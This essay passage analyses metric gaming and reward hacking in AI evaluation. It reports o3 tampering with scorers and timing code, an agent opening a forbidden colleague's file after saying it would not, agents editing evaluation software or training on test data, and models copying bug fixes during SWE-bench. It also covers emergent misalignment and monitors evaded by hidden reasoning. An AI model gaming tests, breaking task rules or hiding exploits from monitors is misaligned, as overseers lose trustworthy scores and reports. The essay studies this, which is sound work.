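Arena has fully adopted only the last one. Since September 2025, it has also marked a model's score as "preliminary" if the model was tested anonymously before release, until enough fresh votes arrive. LMArena had first proposed doing this only for models from companies that tested more than ten at once, and had set the threshold at 2,000 fresh votes. The current rule covers more models but doesn't specify how many votes are needed.

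Another rule directly addresses the Llama 4 case. A company that wants a public score shortly before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can be tested again. The April version of the rules, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let a company choose the system prompt (the standing instructions its model receives) when Arena tested a public model. The October version no longer mentions this.

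Arena also now gives more weight to battles between models that appear less often, so that frequent appearances should not bias a score, and drops votes from users with statistically odd voting patterns. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles. In these battles, people tended to favour the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had already been talking to, so Arena corrected for both. Favouring the left-hand answer is a clearer case of bias than favouring longer answers, because position has nothing to do with quality.

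New leaderboards rely less on preference alone. One from June 2026 tracks how agents behave at work, such as how often users have to correct them, and one from July adds factual accuracy. In October, Arena introduced an "Alignment Index" that counts failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. A long or friendly answer should help less on these measures, but companies can still try many variants in private. Readers can now see when a score depends on votes from before the release, but they still can't see how many other variants the company tried.

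## Does gaming a metric require intention?

Arena said that Meta had read its rules differently, which left open whether Meta had meant to mislead anyone. The Llama 4 score misled readers either way. People disagree about whether the word *gaming* should depend on intent.

On the *result view*, a metric has been gamed when it rises by means that do not improve the goal correspondingly. The *intention view* also requires an agent who knows the goal and works against it.

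The best argument for the result view is that people who rely on the number are equally worse off whether or not anyone intended to game it. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a learning program learned to circle and hit the same bonus targets because this scored more than finishing the race. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that the program had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented, so it could not have known that it was gaming anything. Its score was still useless as a measure of racing. The intention view would also reward ignorance, since a team could escape the charge by never checking its training data for test questions.

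The best argument for the intention view is that intention helps predict what happens next. If a team's best variant was merely lucky, its score falls on new questions and nothing more happens. By contrast, when parts of Volkswagen's cars began to fail, engineers made the software better at recognising the emissions test. An agent that aims for a high score will look for another exploit when someone blocks the first, and may try to hide it. Selection can also favour exploits that escape notice, but only after they arise by chance.

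The intention view also deals better with failed attempts. In one of METR's programming tasks, OpenAI's o3 model often wrote code to read answers that it wrongly assumed it had access to. There were no answers, so this could not raise its score. METR still counted these runs as reward hacking, because the model might have learned the behaviour by gaming tasks in training. In another task, models often used operations that the instructions had forbidden, and the imperfect scorer often gave them very high marks. METR left this task out of its count because it couldn't tell whether the models were following a learned strategy or had forgotten the instruction. Under the result view, only the second case would count as gaming.

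CheatBench avoids the dispute by defining cheating as a particular act. Opening a planted proof counts even if the agent reads only the first few lines, admits it, or later rejects the proof. The judge doesn't have to guess at motives, but an agent with an innocent reason gets the same label as one without. CheatBench therefore tries to avoid obviously broken tasks, because an agent that finds contradictory tests, changes them and says so may only be trying to help.

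The choice between the two views matters most for blame. An inflated number has to be corrected whatever caused it, but it would be unfair to accuse a team of cheating because its best variant was lucky. The choice also affects the remedy, since the threat of punishment can deter a hospital manager, who may foresee it, but not a training algorithm, which can't. It therefore helps to ask separately whether gaming occurred and whether anyone intended it. An unsuccessful attempt, such as o3's search for answers, then counts as attempted gaming.

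### From blind selection to deception

Suppose a company wants satisfied customers and ranks its support offices by their average customer survey score. Some offices happen to send the survey only after they have solved a customer's problem. They score higher, so head office tells the others to copy their procedures, and the company's average rises even though the service is no better. If nobody has noticed the timing, this is *selection without intention*.

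A manager might leave complaints about late deliveries out of a customer satisfaction survey, on the grounds that the delivery firm was at fault, but keep the praise for early ones. If she sincerely thinks this is fair, it is *self-serving judgement*. If she no longer distinguishes the survey score from customers' satisfaction, it is *surrogation*. If she deletes bad scores and presents the rest as complete, it is *knowing deception*.

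| | Where it can occur | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection without intention | At all four levels | The exploit spreads because it scores well, and nobody involved had identified it |
| Self-serving judgement | Among people in teams and institutions, and people who run or use a deployed system | They check unwelcome results more strictly than welcome ones |
| Surrogation | Among the same people | They keep pursuing the metric when it no longer pays |
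| Knowing deception | Among people at any level; disputed for models | Records of a plan, concealment, or behaviour that changes when someone is watching |

A training algorithm can only select. It is harder to say whether a trained model can deceive knowingly. The feedback loop in a deployed system has no aims either, but spammers knowingly rewrite their messages to get past a filter. Teams and institutions consist of people, so all four can occur there.

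Self-serving judgement can inflate a score without anyone making a false statement. Suppose a model's true score is 50%, each test has a standard error of 2 points, and the team looks for a software fault whenever the result is below 50%. It always finds a real fault that doesn't affect the score, fixes it and reports a second run. The team reports the first result half the time, and those results average 51.6%. Otherwise it reports the second run, which averages 50%, so the average reported score is 50.8%. Each correction is defensible on its own, so evidence of bias would have to come from records of whether the team ever looked for faults after a good result.

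*Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants made words from anagrams and researchers could check their claims. Participants produced similar numbers of correct words whether they were paid for reaching a target, for each word, or for beating other participants. But they claimed significantly more words they hadn't earned when they had a target. Honest mistakes should be about equally common under all three schemes, so the difference suggests that the target influenced what people claimed. The experiment doesn't distinguish deliberate lies from a generous view of what counts as a word.

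### A model that wrote one thing and did another

One of CheatBench's protein-design tasks provides an unusually clear case of a model acting against what it had written. The prompt asked the agent, Claude Opus 5, to design a protein that binds to a given target, so that its manager could assess its abilities. A leftover log gave the location of designs that a colleague had submitted. After the checker had rejected seven designs, the agent wrote that it would search for the colleague's files, which might be useful earlier work. According to the recorded summary of its reasoning, the agent then concluded that submitting someone else's work would misrepresent its abilities and that it should neither look at the file nor copy it, but its next command displayed the beginning of the file.

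The model is unlikely to have misunderstood the task, since it had just stated the rule and the reason for it. The trace is weaker evidence of a plan to deceive, because the published excerpt ends when the model opens the file, before it could have copied a design or told its manager. The text is also a summary, so it may omit a change of mind. A person who did the same might be showing weakness of will, which means acting intentionally but against one's own better judgement. Phan and colleagues chose the trace as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how common the pattern is.

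In June 2025, METR asked the model o3 about its own exploits. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program instead searched the running scoring software for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned that. It also switched off a step the scorer needed to measure time, so the program seemed to finish almost instantly. METR asked o3 whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its exploits were what the user wanted.

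The ten answers show that o3 could recognise the exploit when asked about it, but they don't show that it made the same judgement before it acted.

METR also tested whether clearer instructions would help by trying four additions to the prompt on another task, with 20 runs each. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and o3 still planned an exploit in most runs. When the prompt said that the model's work would help scientists and have real consequences, o3 planned an exploit in 14 of 20 runs, although METR thought the model might have found that story contrived.

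Those results are hard to explain as a simple misunderstanding. METR acknowledges that a model may treat its tasks as a game in which unusual solutions are welcome, but that is less plausible once the prompt forbids cheating. Misunderstanding is a better explanation for GPT-6 Astra, which almost stopped cheating in CheatBench after a similar reminder.

The behaviour could also be a habit learned in training. o3 received no reward for its scores on METR's tests, so METR takes the model's exploits there as evidence of what training had rewarded. A model could have such a habit even if it can describe the behaviour as wrong.

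### Permission during training

A study that Anthropic published in November 2025 suggests that a model trained to exploit a test learns more than the outward act, because the effects of the training depend on whether its developers permitted the exploit. Anthropic trained models on programming tasks with exploitable tests. Models that learned the exploits also began to misbehave in unrelated situations, for instance by sabotaging safety research, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. When the training instructions described the exploits as acceptable, models still learned them, but the wider misbehaviour did not follow. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes the study and replicates its main result.

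One interpretation is that a model that breaks a rule to earn a reward becomes more willing to break rules in general, while a model with permission breaks no rule. Another possible explanation is purely statistical. Cheating often appears alongside other bad behaviour in the text that models learn from, and permission may weaken that association. Under either explanation, the result supports the intention view, because two models can exploit the same tests and develop different dispositions.

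Jose and Stastny used Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which an honest solution generally couldn't pass. The prompt told the model about exploits such as ending the program before the tests ran. The researchers then measured its behaviour in other situations, including one where it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that had learned the exploits without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure of misbehaviour. Models that had learned them with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

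The researchers then tried giving the permission in advance, by training the model before the programming tasks on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix flaws. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably, defended this opinion when challenged, and judged its own exploits more leniently. But once it had learned to exploit the tests, it misbehaved more than the model trained without the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and even the best was worse than every run of the other model.

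Permission therefore seems to work when it accompanies the act, but a general opinion that such acts are fine did not have the same effect. Another set of documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, and models that read these documents before learning to cheat reasoned more in that way. Jose and Stastny suspect that their documents could add this new association but not override the existing one between cheating and other misconduct. They tested one model in one environment, and a company might use far more training data.

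The effect of permission during training is uncertain. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated Anthropic's experiments for the UK's AI Security Institute, using models that anyone can download. The models usually learned the exploits, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. They also trained one small model six times, each with a different instruction about exploits. Permission brought no clear benefit, and with one run per instruction, chance could explain the differences.

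### Why written reasoning is imperfect evidence

Golechha and colleagues also found cases in which a model worked on the programming problem honestly in its written reasoning, then gave an answer that exploited the test. The prompt had required its reasoning to match its output. Someone who read only the reasoning would have found no sign that the model intended to exploit the test. The mismatch was more common when training penalised the model more heavily for drifting from its original behaviour, but the researchers made only two such comparisons. They suggest that the model may have partly memorised the exploit, in which case it would not need to reason about it.

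Written reasoning can still be informative. METR built a classifier to detect signs of reward hacking, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3. METR then read the reasoning behind the highest-scoring cases and confirmed that its discussion of the exploits was similar to that in the model's output. Training against this evidence could make it less reliable. METR warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches an exploit may teach it to use subtler exploits or to omit the incriminating reasoning.

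People's accounts of their own motives are imperfect evidence too. The difference between Volkswagen cars' emissions in the test and on the road was better evidence than the company's explanations. A model's behavior could provide comparable evidence, even if the model doesn't describe its motives truthfully. For example, it might hide an exploit, abandon it when it no longer raises the score, or use it only when it has reason to think nobody will check.

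### When people come to want the number

A person may be unable to report an intention to game a metric because they no longer distinguish the metric from the goal. *Lost in translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) tested in two experiments how pay affects surrogation, the tendency to treat a measure of a strategy as if it were the strategy. Managers tended to do this less when their pay depended on several measures. The tendency persisted when the researchers removed the incentive, and even when they changed it so that pursuing the measure came at a cost, so wanting the bonus does not fully explain the behavior.

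In a 2013 follow-up, the same researchers found less surrogation among managers who had helped to choose the strategy, but not among those who had only taken part in the discussion. Paul Black and colleagues (2021) found that managers can surrogate just because they see a measure, even when their pay doesn't depend on it. In a field study of 27 managers, however, Jeff Reinking and colleagues found that executives intentionally designed displays of performance figures so that staff would treat the figures as the strategy.

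Jeremiah Bentley (2019) found that paying people based on a measure can first distort their decisions and then change their beliefs about what the measure represents, possibly because they want their beliefs to fit what they have done. If so, deliberate gaming can turn into surrogation, and a manager who would at first have admitted to gaming a target may later sincerely deny it. In Bentley's experiment, people who were given the chance to explain their decisions in writing distorted them less and surrogated less.

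The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a broader change in *Value Capture* (2024). He says value capture happens when someone with rich or still unformed values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, and lets that version dominate their decisions without adapting it. His first example is a couple on holiday in Europe who skipped operas and dinners because they had not reached their daily step count. Surrogation is a mistake about what a metric represents, but people can enter into value capture knowingly. Many buy a step counter because it will motivate them, for example. Nguyen doesn't call it capture if the wearer regularly asks whether counting steps still serves their health and is prepared to stop.

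He separates the two kinds of response in his discussion of American law-school rankings. Administrators reorganised their schools to rise in the rankings because a fall meant fewer donations and applicants, but their own values may not have changed. Many prospective students, however, seemed to want the highest-ranked school for its own sake. An administrator who takes money from a programme for poor local residents to raise the school's rank may know what is being lost, but a captured student may not see any loss.

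Value capture can also happen without changing what people say they value. Nguyen gives the example of an academic who still says that he cares about truth and understanding, but judges each of his articles by its citations and the rank of the journal. Nguyen calls this *application capture*, because the metric now determines how the person applies a value but not how he describes it. Asking him about his values would not reveal this, but seeing whether he gives up on a good article because it is unlikely to attract citations might.

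Value capture also complicates the definition of gaming. If the couple now want steps more than anything else, there is no gap between the metric and their goal. There is a gap only if one compares their behaviour with the goal they had when they bought the device.

### Groups that game a metric when no member means to

Nguyen thinks a metric can capture groups as well as individuals. When the United Nations published the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, the committee responsible warned at length that it was a gross oversimplification. Governments still became intent on rising in the ranking, though no concrete reward depended on it. Calling this capture assumes that a government can have values of its own.

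The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defend a similar assumption in *Group Agency* (2011). On their account, a group is an agent if it forms judgements and goals and acts on them in a reasonably consistent way. Its judgements depend on those of its members but can differ from what most of them believe.

Suppose three hospital managers consider starting the waiting-time clock when a patient enters the hospital rather than when the ambulance arrives. They agree that this would be gaming if recorded waits fell but patients still waited as long as before.

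| | Recorded waits will fall | Patients will wait as long as before | The change is gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Clara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Ben expects the new procedure to get patients treated sooner, and Clara thinks it will only simplify the paperwork. If the managers vote on the change itself, Ben and Clara approve it and Anna objects. If the majority is right about both predictions, the hospital has gamed the metric even though nobody who voted for the change meant to.

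The managers could instead vote on the two predictions and accept whatever follows from them. They would then conclude, as a group, that the change is gaming, although only Anna believes it is. If the hospital went ahead anyway, the group would be acting knowingly. List and Pettit argue that we can hold a group itself responsible if it faces a significant choice, can judge the options and controls what it does. This matters when the blame each member deserves is small compared with the harm.

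An institution can also game a metric without intending to. Suppose 20% of a country's hospitals happen to start timing patients' waits late, and 90% of these meet the waiting-time target each year, compared with 70% of the rest. The ministry replaces every manager who misses the target, and each new manager copies the record-keeping of a randomly chosen hospital that met it. The odds that a hospital starts timing late grow by a factor of 0.9/0.7 each year. The share of such hospitals passes half after six years and reaches 76% after ten, so recorded waits get shorter even though patients wait as long as before.

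Nobody in this example has deceived anyone. The ministry wanted shorter waits, and the new managers copied hospitals that seemed to be doing well. But if somebody tells the ministry that hospitals are starting the clock late, and it keeps the rule and publishes the figures as evidence of better care, the gaming has become deliberate, even though no hospital has changed what it does.

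## Are the four levels one mechanism or several?

The late-starting clock spread from hospital to hospital in the same way that an exploit spread through a model's training attempts. Such parallels suggest that gaming might be a single process at all four levels. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, published by Jiacheng Wang and Jinbin Huang in March 2026, makes the most developed argument for this. The paper adapts Holmström and Milgrom's model of an employee with several tasks and applies it only to AI agents. Since the theory began with employees, it should also cover teachers, hospital managers and development teams.

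### One budget and many qualities

Wang and Huang start from four assumptions that they think no alignment researcher could deny. A piece of work has several qualities, such as accuracy and clarity. The evaluation captures only some of them. The agent responds to the evaluation, and its effort is limited.

Each quality has a value w to the designers, and each measured quality also has a weight r in the evaluation. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the evaluation drives the agent. The rest of its behaviour comes from the designers' goal, which it has partly adopted. The agent therefore acts as if a measured quality were worth λr + (1 − λ)w and an unmeasured one only (1 − λ)w. Dividing by w gives the *distortion index*:

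D = λr/w + (1 − λ) for a measured quality

D = 1 − λ for an unmeasured quality

Wang and Huang prove that an agent never gives unmeasured qualities more effort than the designers would want, and usually gives them less. When it gives them less, the total value of the work is below the best possible. Unmeasured qualities always have the lowest index, so an agent that gave one of them too much effort would have to give every other quality too much as well, which would exceed its budget.

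Suppose there are two equally valuable qualities, the evaluation measures one of them with r = w = 1, and λ is 0.5. The agent has 8 units of effort, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. D is 1 for the measured quality and 0.5 for the other. With square-root returns, the agent divides its effort in proportion to D², or 4 to 1, as the teacher divided her hours when her bonus added an extra weight of 1. It therefore spends 6.4 units on the measured quality and 1.6 on the other, for a total value of about 3.79 instead of the 4 that an even split would give.

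The model also explains some familiar faults of chatbots. If raters struggle to tell an unwelcome truth from a pleasant error, r/w is higher for user satisfaction than for accuracy, and the agent puts too much effort into pleasing people.

### Where the argument is weaker than it looks

The second assumption is not enough for the proof. Suppose a rater gives each answer one overall mark that exactly matches its total value to the designers. The mark reduces many qualities to one number, but r equals w for all of them, so D is 1 and the agent divides its effort ideally. Wang and Huang object that a single score discards most of the information about the work, but the agent doesn't need that information to maximise the designers' objective, which is also a single number in the model. Distortion occurs when an evaluation ignores some qualities or weights them wrongly. Nearly every real metric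 does this, but it has to be shown case by case.

The index also has a faulty cut-off. Wang and Huang state that a measured quality with D below 1 gets too little effort. If r falls to 0.5 in the example, D for the measured quality is 0.75, yet the agent spends 5.5 units on it instead of the ideal 4, because the other quality's D is even lower. With a fixed budget, whether a quality gets too much or too little effort depends on how its D compares with the others.

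A more important limitation is that the theorem compares the agent with an ideal one. Suppose an untrained model wastes three quarters of its effort and spends 1 unit on each quality, for a total value of 2. If training leads it to spend 6.4 units on one quality and 1.6 on the other, both improve and the total rises to 3.79. This is distortion in Wang and Huang's sense, but it wouldn't count as reward hacking under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, which requires a result worse than the starting point. The fixed budget also matters, since about 11% more effort would make up for the loss relative to the ideal in this example.

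The model also treats the qualities as separate. In practice, checking a calculation may improve both the answer, which the evaluation measures, and the explanation, which it doesn't. Let e₁ and e₂ be the efforts on the measured and unmeasured qualities. If each unit of e₁ improves the unmeasured quality as much as s units of e₂ would, that quality becomes √(e₂ + s·e₁).

| Spillover (s) | Ideal effort on the measured quality | Agent's effort on it | Ideal total value | Agent's total value |
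|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 6.4 | 4.00 | 3.79 |
| 0.25 | 6.1 | 8.0 | 4.32 | 4.24 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 4.83 | 4.83 |

Wang and Huang acknowledge spillovers but say they reduce the distortion without eliminating it, as long as some unmeasured quality is imperfectly correlated with the measured ones. In the last row the distortion disappears, because the designers themselves would put all the effort into the measured quality. Spillovers can also be harmful. If flattery makes an answer less accurate, effort spent on pleasing the user reduces accuracy directly, as well as taking effort away from it.

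In Wang and Huang's second theorem, each pair of an agent's tools can introduce a new quality, such as whether the agent passed the right result from one tool to the other. If every tool and every pair adds one quality, ten tools produce 55 and fifty produce 1,275. An evaluation that covers two qualities per tool covers 36% of them with ten tools but only 8% with fifty. Wang and Huang conclude that gaming becomes more severe without limit as the agent gains tools.

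Coverage shrinks as the agent gets more tools, but the loss need not grow. With equal values, r = w and λ = 0.5, the agent loses 5.7% of the ideal value with ten tools and 3.0% with fifty. It half shares the designers' goal, so it spreads its effort more evenly when the evaluation rewards little of the work. If the evaluation's total weight instead stays fixed however few qualities it covers, the loss rises from 17% to 50%. Wang and Huang propose testing their prediction by giving the same model larger sets of tools, but report no experiment.

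The claim that capable agents will start making their work harder to assess remains a conjecture. It implies that beyond some level of capability, a more capable agent could leave its designers worse off. The partial proof does not establish whether there is a single such threshold.

Anyone applying the index also needs to know which version they are using. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, calculates a "distortion index" from the number of tests that cover each quality. This version is 1 for a quality with no tests, whereas Wang and Huang's index is at its lowest for such a quality. The *reward-lens* version also leaves out how much the designers value each quality.

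### Gaming without any shift of effort

Some of the clearest cases of gaming don't fit the effort model. When the bank's forecasts raised the number of defaults, nobody neglected one task in favour of another. In Wang and Huang's model, more effort improves the work, but twice as many analysts would still have arrived at the same 20 defaults.

Selection on noise can inflate a score even when no agent responds to the metric. The top scorer among the team's twenty equally good variants scored about 19 points too high, although none of the variants responded to the test. Wang and Huang's model has no measurement error, so it can't produce this excess.

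It also handles falsified records poorly, because an agent in the model can raise its score only by producing more of a measured quality. Treating the mark on an answer sheet and the pupil's knowledge as separate qualities doesn't solve this. The school places no value on a mark that a teacher has written in, so w is 0 for that quality, and the index requires dividing by w.

*Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* proposes a different single mechanism. It argues that any proxy measure in a competitive social system becomes a target for the competitors, which makes every such system susceptible to Goodhart's law. This explains well why companies and schools put so much pressure on their metrics. It doesn't explain the bank example, which involved no competitor, and it explains the source of the pressure better than it explains how the link between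 the metric and the goal breaks.

*Building less-flawed metrics* lists several causes of metric failure: a lack of suitable data, imperfect correlation, misuse of correlations that creates perverse incentives, and confusion about the goal. Only the third is mainly about incentives. The paper's example of a lack of suitable data is the h-index, a measure of a scientist's output based on citations, which the physicist J. E. Hirsch recommended partly because it was easy to look up.

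Effort distortion, selection on noise, feedback through the data and direct tampering are therefore better treated as different mechanisms, but they don't correspond one-to-one to the four levels. Noise can mislead a ministry as easily as a development team. Institutions can have feedback loops too, as when a school's high ranking attracts stronger pupils who raise its next ranking. Each level has a process that selects for the metric, and this is enough for one level to make gaming at another worse.

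### How one level affects another

Suppose a team trains twenty variants of equal ability. Their scores differ because some exploit a flaw in the test more than others, which adds variation with a standard deviation of 4 points, and because of luck, which adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 3 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²) = 5 points, and the highest-scoring variant typically scores about 9 points above the average. About 6 of those points come from the exploit and 3 from luck.

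The team did not have to reward the exploit in training, because it selected for the exploit by choosing the variant with the highest score. If management ties bonuses to the score and the team responds by trying a hundred variants, the winner scores about 12.5 points above the average, and 8 of those points come from the exploit. The team might then train its next models to imitate the winner's answers, which would spread the exploit to all of them. If customers also like such answers, their approval enters the data for the following round.

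OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o had several of these links, because users' approval influenced both the training reward and the decision to launch. No public evidence shows how much pressure management put on the team.

In the example with twenty variants, the gains from the exploit and from luck add up, and fresh questions with the same flaw would remove only the 3 points of luck. But sometimes one kind of gaming hides another. Suppose a model can answer 50 of 100 questions without any leaked answers. Its training data contained the answers to 40 questions, 20 of which it could have answered anyway, and a file on the test computer lists the same 40 answers. The model scores 70. If the tester deletes the file, the model still scores 70 from memory. If the developers instead remove the leaked answers from its training data, it still scores 70 by reading the file. Someone who checked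 one cause at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although removing both would lower the score by 20 points.

Gaming can also move to another part of the work when someone polices one part. In the effort model, suppose an agent has 9 units of effort for three equally valuable qualities, again with λ = 0.5 and r = w. If the evaluation measures only the first quality, the agent spends 6, 1.5 and 1.5 units, for a total value of 4.90. If it also measures the second, the split becomes 4, 4 and 1. The total value rises to 5.00, but the third quality loses a third of its effort.

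### AI agents in place of the team

Rules against one exploit may leave others open, as happened when *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents to do a development team's work. Each agent got a small language model, a benchmark to improve it on, and ten hours with one processor. The agent wrote the training code, found the data and submitted a trained model. In early trials, one agent edited the evaluation software to inflate its scores, and another downloaded a finished model instead of training the one it was given. The researchers added rules and an AI judge to detect violations.

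A later audit of more agents found 23 cases of contamination across five of them. Some agents loaded the test questions directly as training data. Others copied test problems into their scripts as "synthetic" examples, or studied which questions the model failed and wrote training data to match. Gaming may have moved from the evaluation software to the training data, but this was not a controlled comparison, and the larger audit may simply have found exploits that the early trials missed. The old exploit also recurred once, when Kimi K2.5 submitted a ready-made model after its own training attempts had failed.

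These cases cross the boundary between the model level and the team level. A trained model, the agent, does the optimising, but it chooses the training data, the settings and the version to submit, as a team normally would. The small model that takes the test has learned only what the agent gave it. The clearest description is gaming by a model that uses a team's methods, because the agent's instructions and training affect whether it looks for an exploit, while its access to the test data affects whether it finds one.

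Instructions seem to affect whether agents cheat. In preliminary runs on the same benchmark with only a few models, *BAITBENCH* (2026) removed the four rules that forbid particular cheats, and the agents then cheated in four of five cases. Some contamination was probably accidental, as it can be for people. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on data from BFCL, a function-calling test, because the dataset's "train" section contained the test questions.

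Claude Opus 4.6 had both the highest score, 23.2%, and the most contamination flags, 12 in 84 runs. Eight of the flags concerned HumanEval, a coding test that accounted for only 12 of the runs. In one case, the agent renamed copied functions but kept their logic and tests, which is close to the behaviour Wang and Huang conjecture. Rank and colleagues' results are weak evidence for their suggestion that more capable agents are better at finding exploits, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no flags.

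Effort distortion is extreme here because each agent trains a model for a single benchmark and has no reason to preserve anything else. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol trained the base model Qwen3-4B to 93.5% on BFCL, compared with 84.0% for the developer's official version. Across all seven benchmarks, the agent's models averaged 36.5% and the official version 44.8%, even though the agent could train a separate model for each benchmark and the official version had to cover them all. The 93.5% may be an accurate measure of function calling, but it would be misleading evidence that the agent had built a better general assistant.

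### Counting the work that an AI leads

AI agents already do some of this work at the companies that build them. Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company used a six-step scale developed by the research group Epoch AI. "Leads" is the fifth step, where an AI system completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Anthropic said none of the work it measured was fully autonomous.

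If Claude leads a quarter of the work, it may also make some of the choices that determine a new model's score. The 26% doesn't show how many of these choices it includes, and the supervisors can still overrule them. But supervision has limits at this scale. Each week, Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work for further automated review, and about 50 cases reached people.

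The 26% is also a metric, and it could rise without a matching gain in research. METR (2026) notes in a survey of AI use that people may take on extra tasks that are worth doing only because AI does them quickly. A reader's comment on Redwood Research's blog makes a similar objection to any measure of the share of work done by AI. Suppose a company has 100 tasks and its AI system leads 10 of them. If the staff add 20 minor tasks for the system to lead, the AI-led share rises from 10% to 25%, but the original work gets done no faster. There is no evidence that Anthropic's staff did this to raise the figure. The company built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, it acknowledged the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

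Other measures of the same company differ widely. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive, while METR found that benchmark scores had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR regarded the staff's estimates as very weak evidence and warned that its own figure relied on easily verified tasks and might overstate the real improvement. A company could truthfully cite any of the three numbers, and each would give readers a very different idea of how much AI had accelerated its research.

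### Evaluators with their own interests

METR's involvement raises another difficulty for the scheme, because organisations that run tests and publish findings need things from the companies they assess, as the Arena does. METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given METR access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR to make the November assessment, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

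An evaluator that softened its rules or findings to keep a company's cooperation would be gaming at the institution level, even though the inflated score would belong to the company's model. Unlike the other institutions, an evaluator chooses the test, the scoring rule and which results to publish. The team that developed the model could benefit from the inflated score even if it had been entirely honest.

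METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard it can be for outsiders to rule this out. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and publish its main conclusions about risk.

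None of this suggests that METR changed its conclusions to please Anthropic, and it is unclear which conclusion would have pleased the company. A finding that Anthropic's research had roughly doubled in speed might attract investors, but it was awkward for a chief executive who had just called on the industry to slow down.

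## How can one tell at which level a score was gamed, and what prevents it?

Outsiders who can't see a company's records can often still repeat a test with one thing changed. This can reveal how a score was inflated, which the score alone doesn't show, because each kind of gaming depends on something a tester can remove. An agent that copies answers needs a file or website to copy from, and a team that published its luckiest result relies on the questions on which it was lucky.

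| Level | Diagnostic test | Countermeasure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Read the transcripts, then rerun the tasks with the shortcut closed | Close exploits and give no credit for runs that used them | Shortcuts nobody has thought of; answers remembered from training |
| Team | Score the finished model on new items | Private tests, limited feedback, disclosure of every run | Quirks that the new items share with the old |
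| Deployed system | Compare users with a random group that the system's output doesn't reach | Keep such a group and judge new versions by its data | Effects that spread from one group to the other |
| Institution | Compare the metric with a measure of the same goal that carries no reward | Independent audits and unannounced checks | New definitions under which every record is correct |

Changing one thing at a time isn't enough if a model has memorised the answers and can also read them in a file. The tester has to remove both sources in the same run. The programming benchmark SWE-bench had both problems, along with faulty tests.

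### A diagnosis of SWE-bench

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair software. Each problem comes from a bug that programmers have already fixed in an open-source project. The model gets the bug report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a fix of its own. Hidden tests check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works. OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of these problems and in 2024 published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, which companies regularly cited when they launched models. A later benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, has 731 public tasks that are longer and more realistic.

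Someone has already fixed every bug in the test, so an agent may be able to find the answer while taking it. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, measured this. An auditing agent read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 working on SWE-bench Pro, without knowing which attempts had passed. In 57% of them, Opus had found the fix on the public web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it had extracted the fix from the project's history, which came with the task. Altogether, 63% of its successful attempts had retrieved the fix.

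Cursor then reran the benchmark in a stricter harness that deleted the project's history before the agent started and blocked the internet, except for sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a percentage point.

Correcting Opus 4.8's score from the transcripts alone would have understated its ability. If Cursor had counted every retrieved fix as a failure, the model would have scored about 32%, but it scored 73.0% when it couldn't look anything up. It could apparently repair most of the bugs whose fixes it had copied. A rerun with the shortcut closed therefore measures a model's honest ability better than any rule for rescoring the old attempts, such as the three METR tried on GPT-5.6 Sol.

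Some of the 14-point gap may arise because blocking the web also removes documentation that an honest programmer would use. The gap also depends on the prompt, since Jain notes that agents tried to cheat more often when told to keep working without stopping. Cursor was testing a competitor's model alongside its own, but the findings do not favor Cursor. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test, its own Composer 2.5 ranked ninth of eighteen entries in the ordinary harness and last in the strict one.

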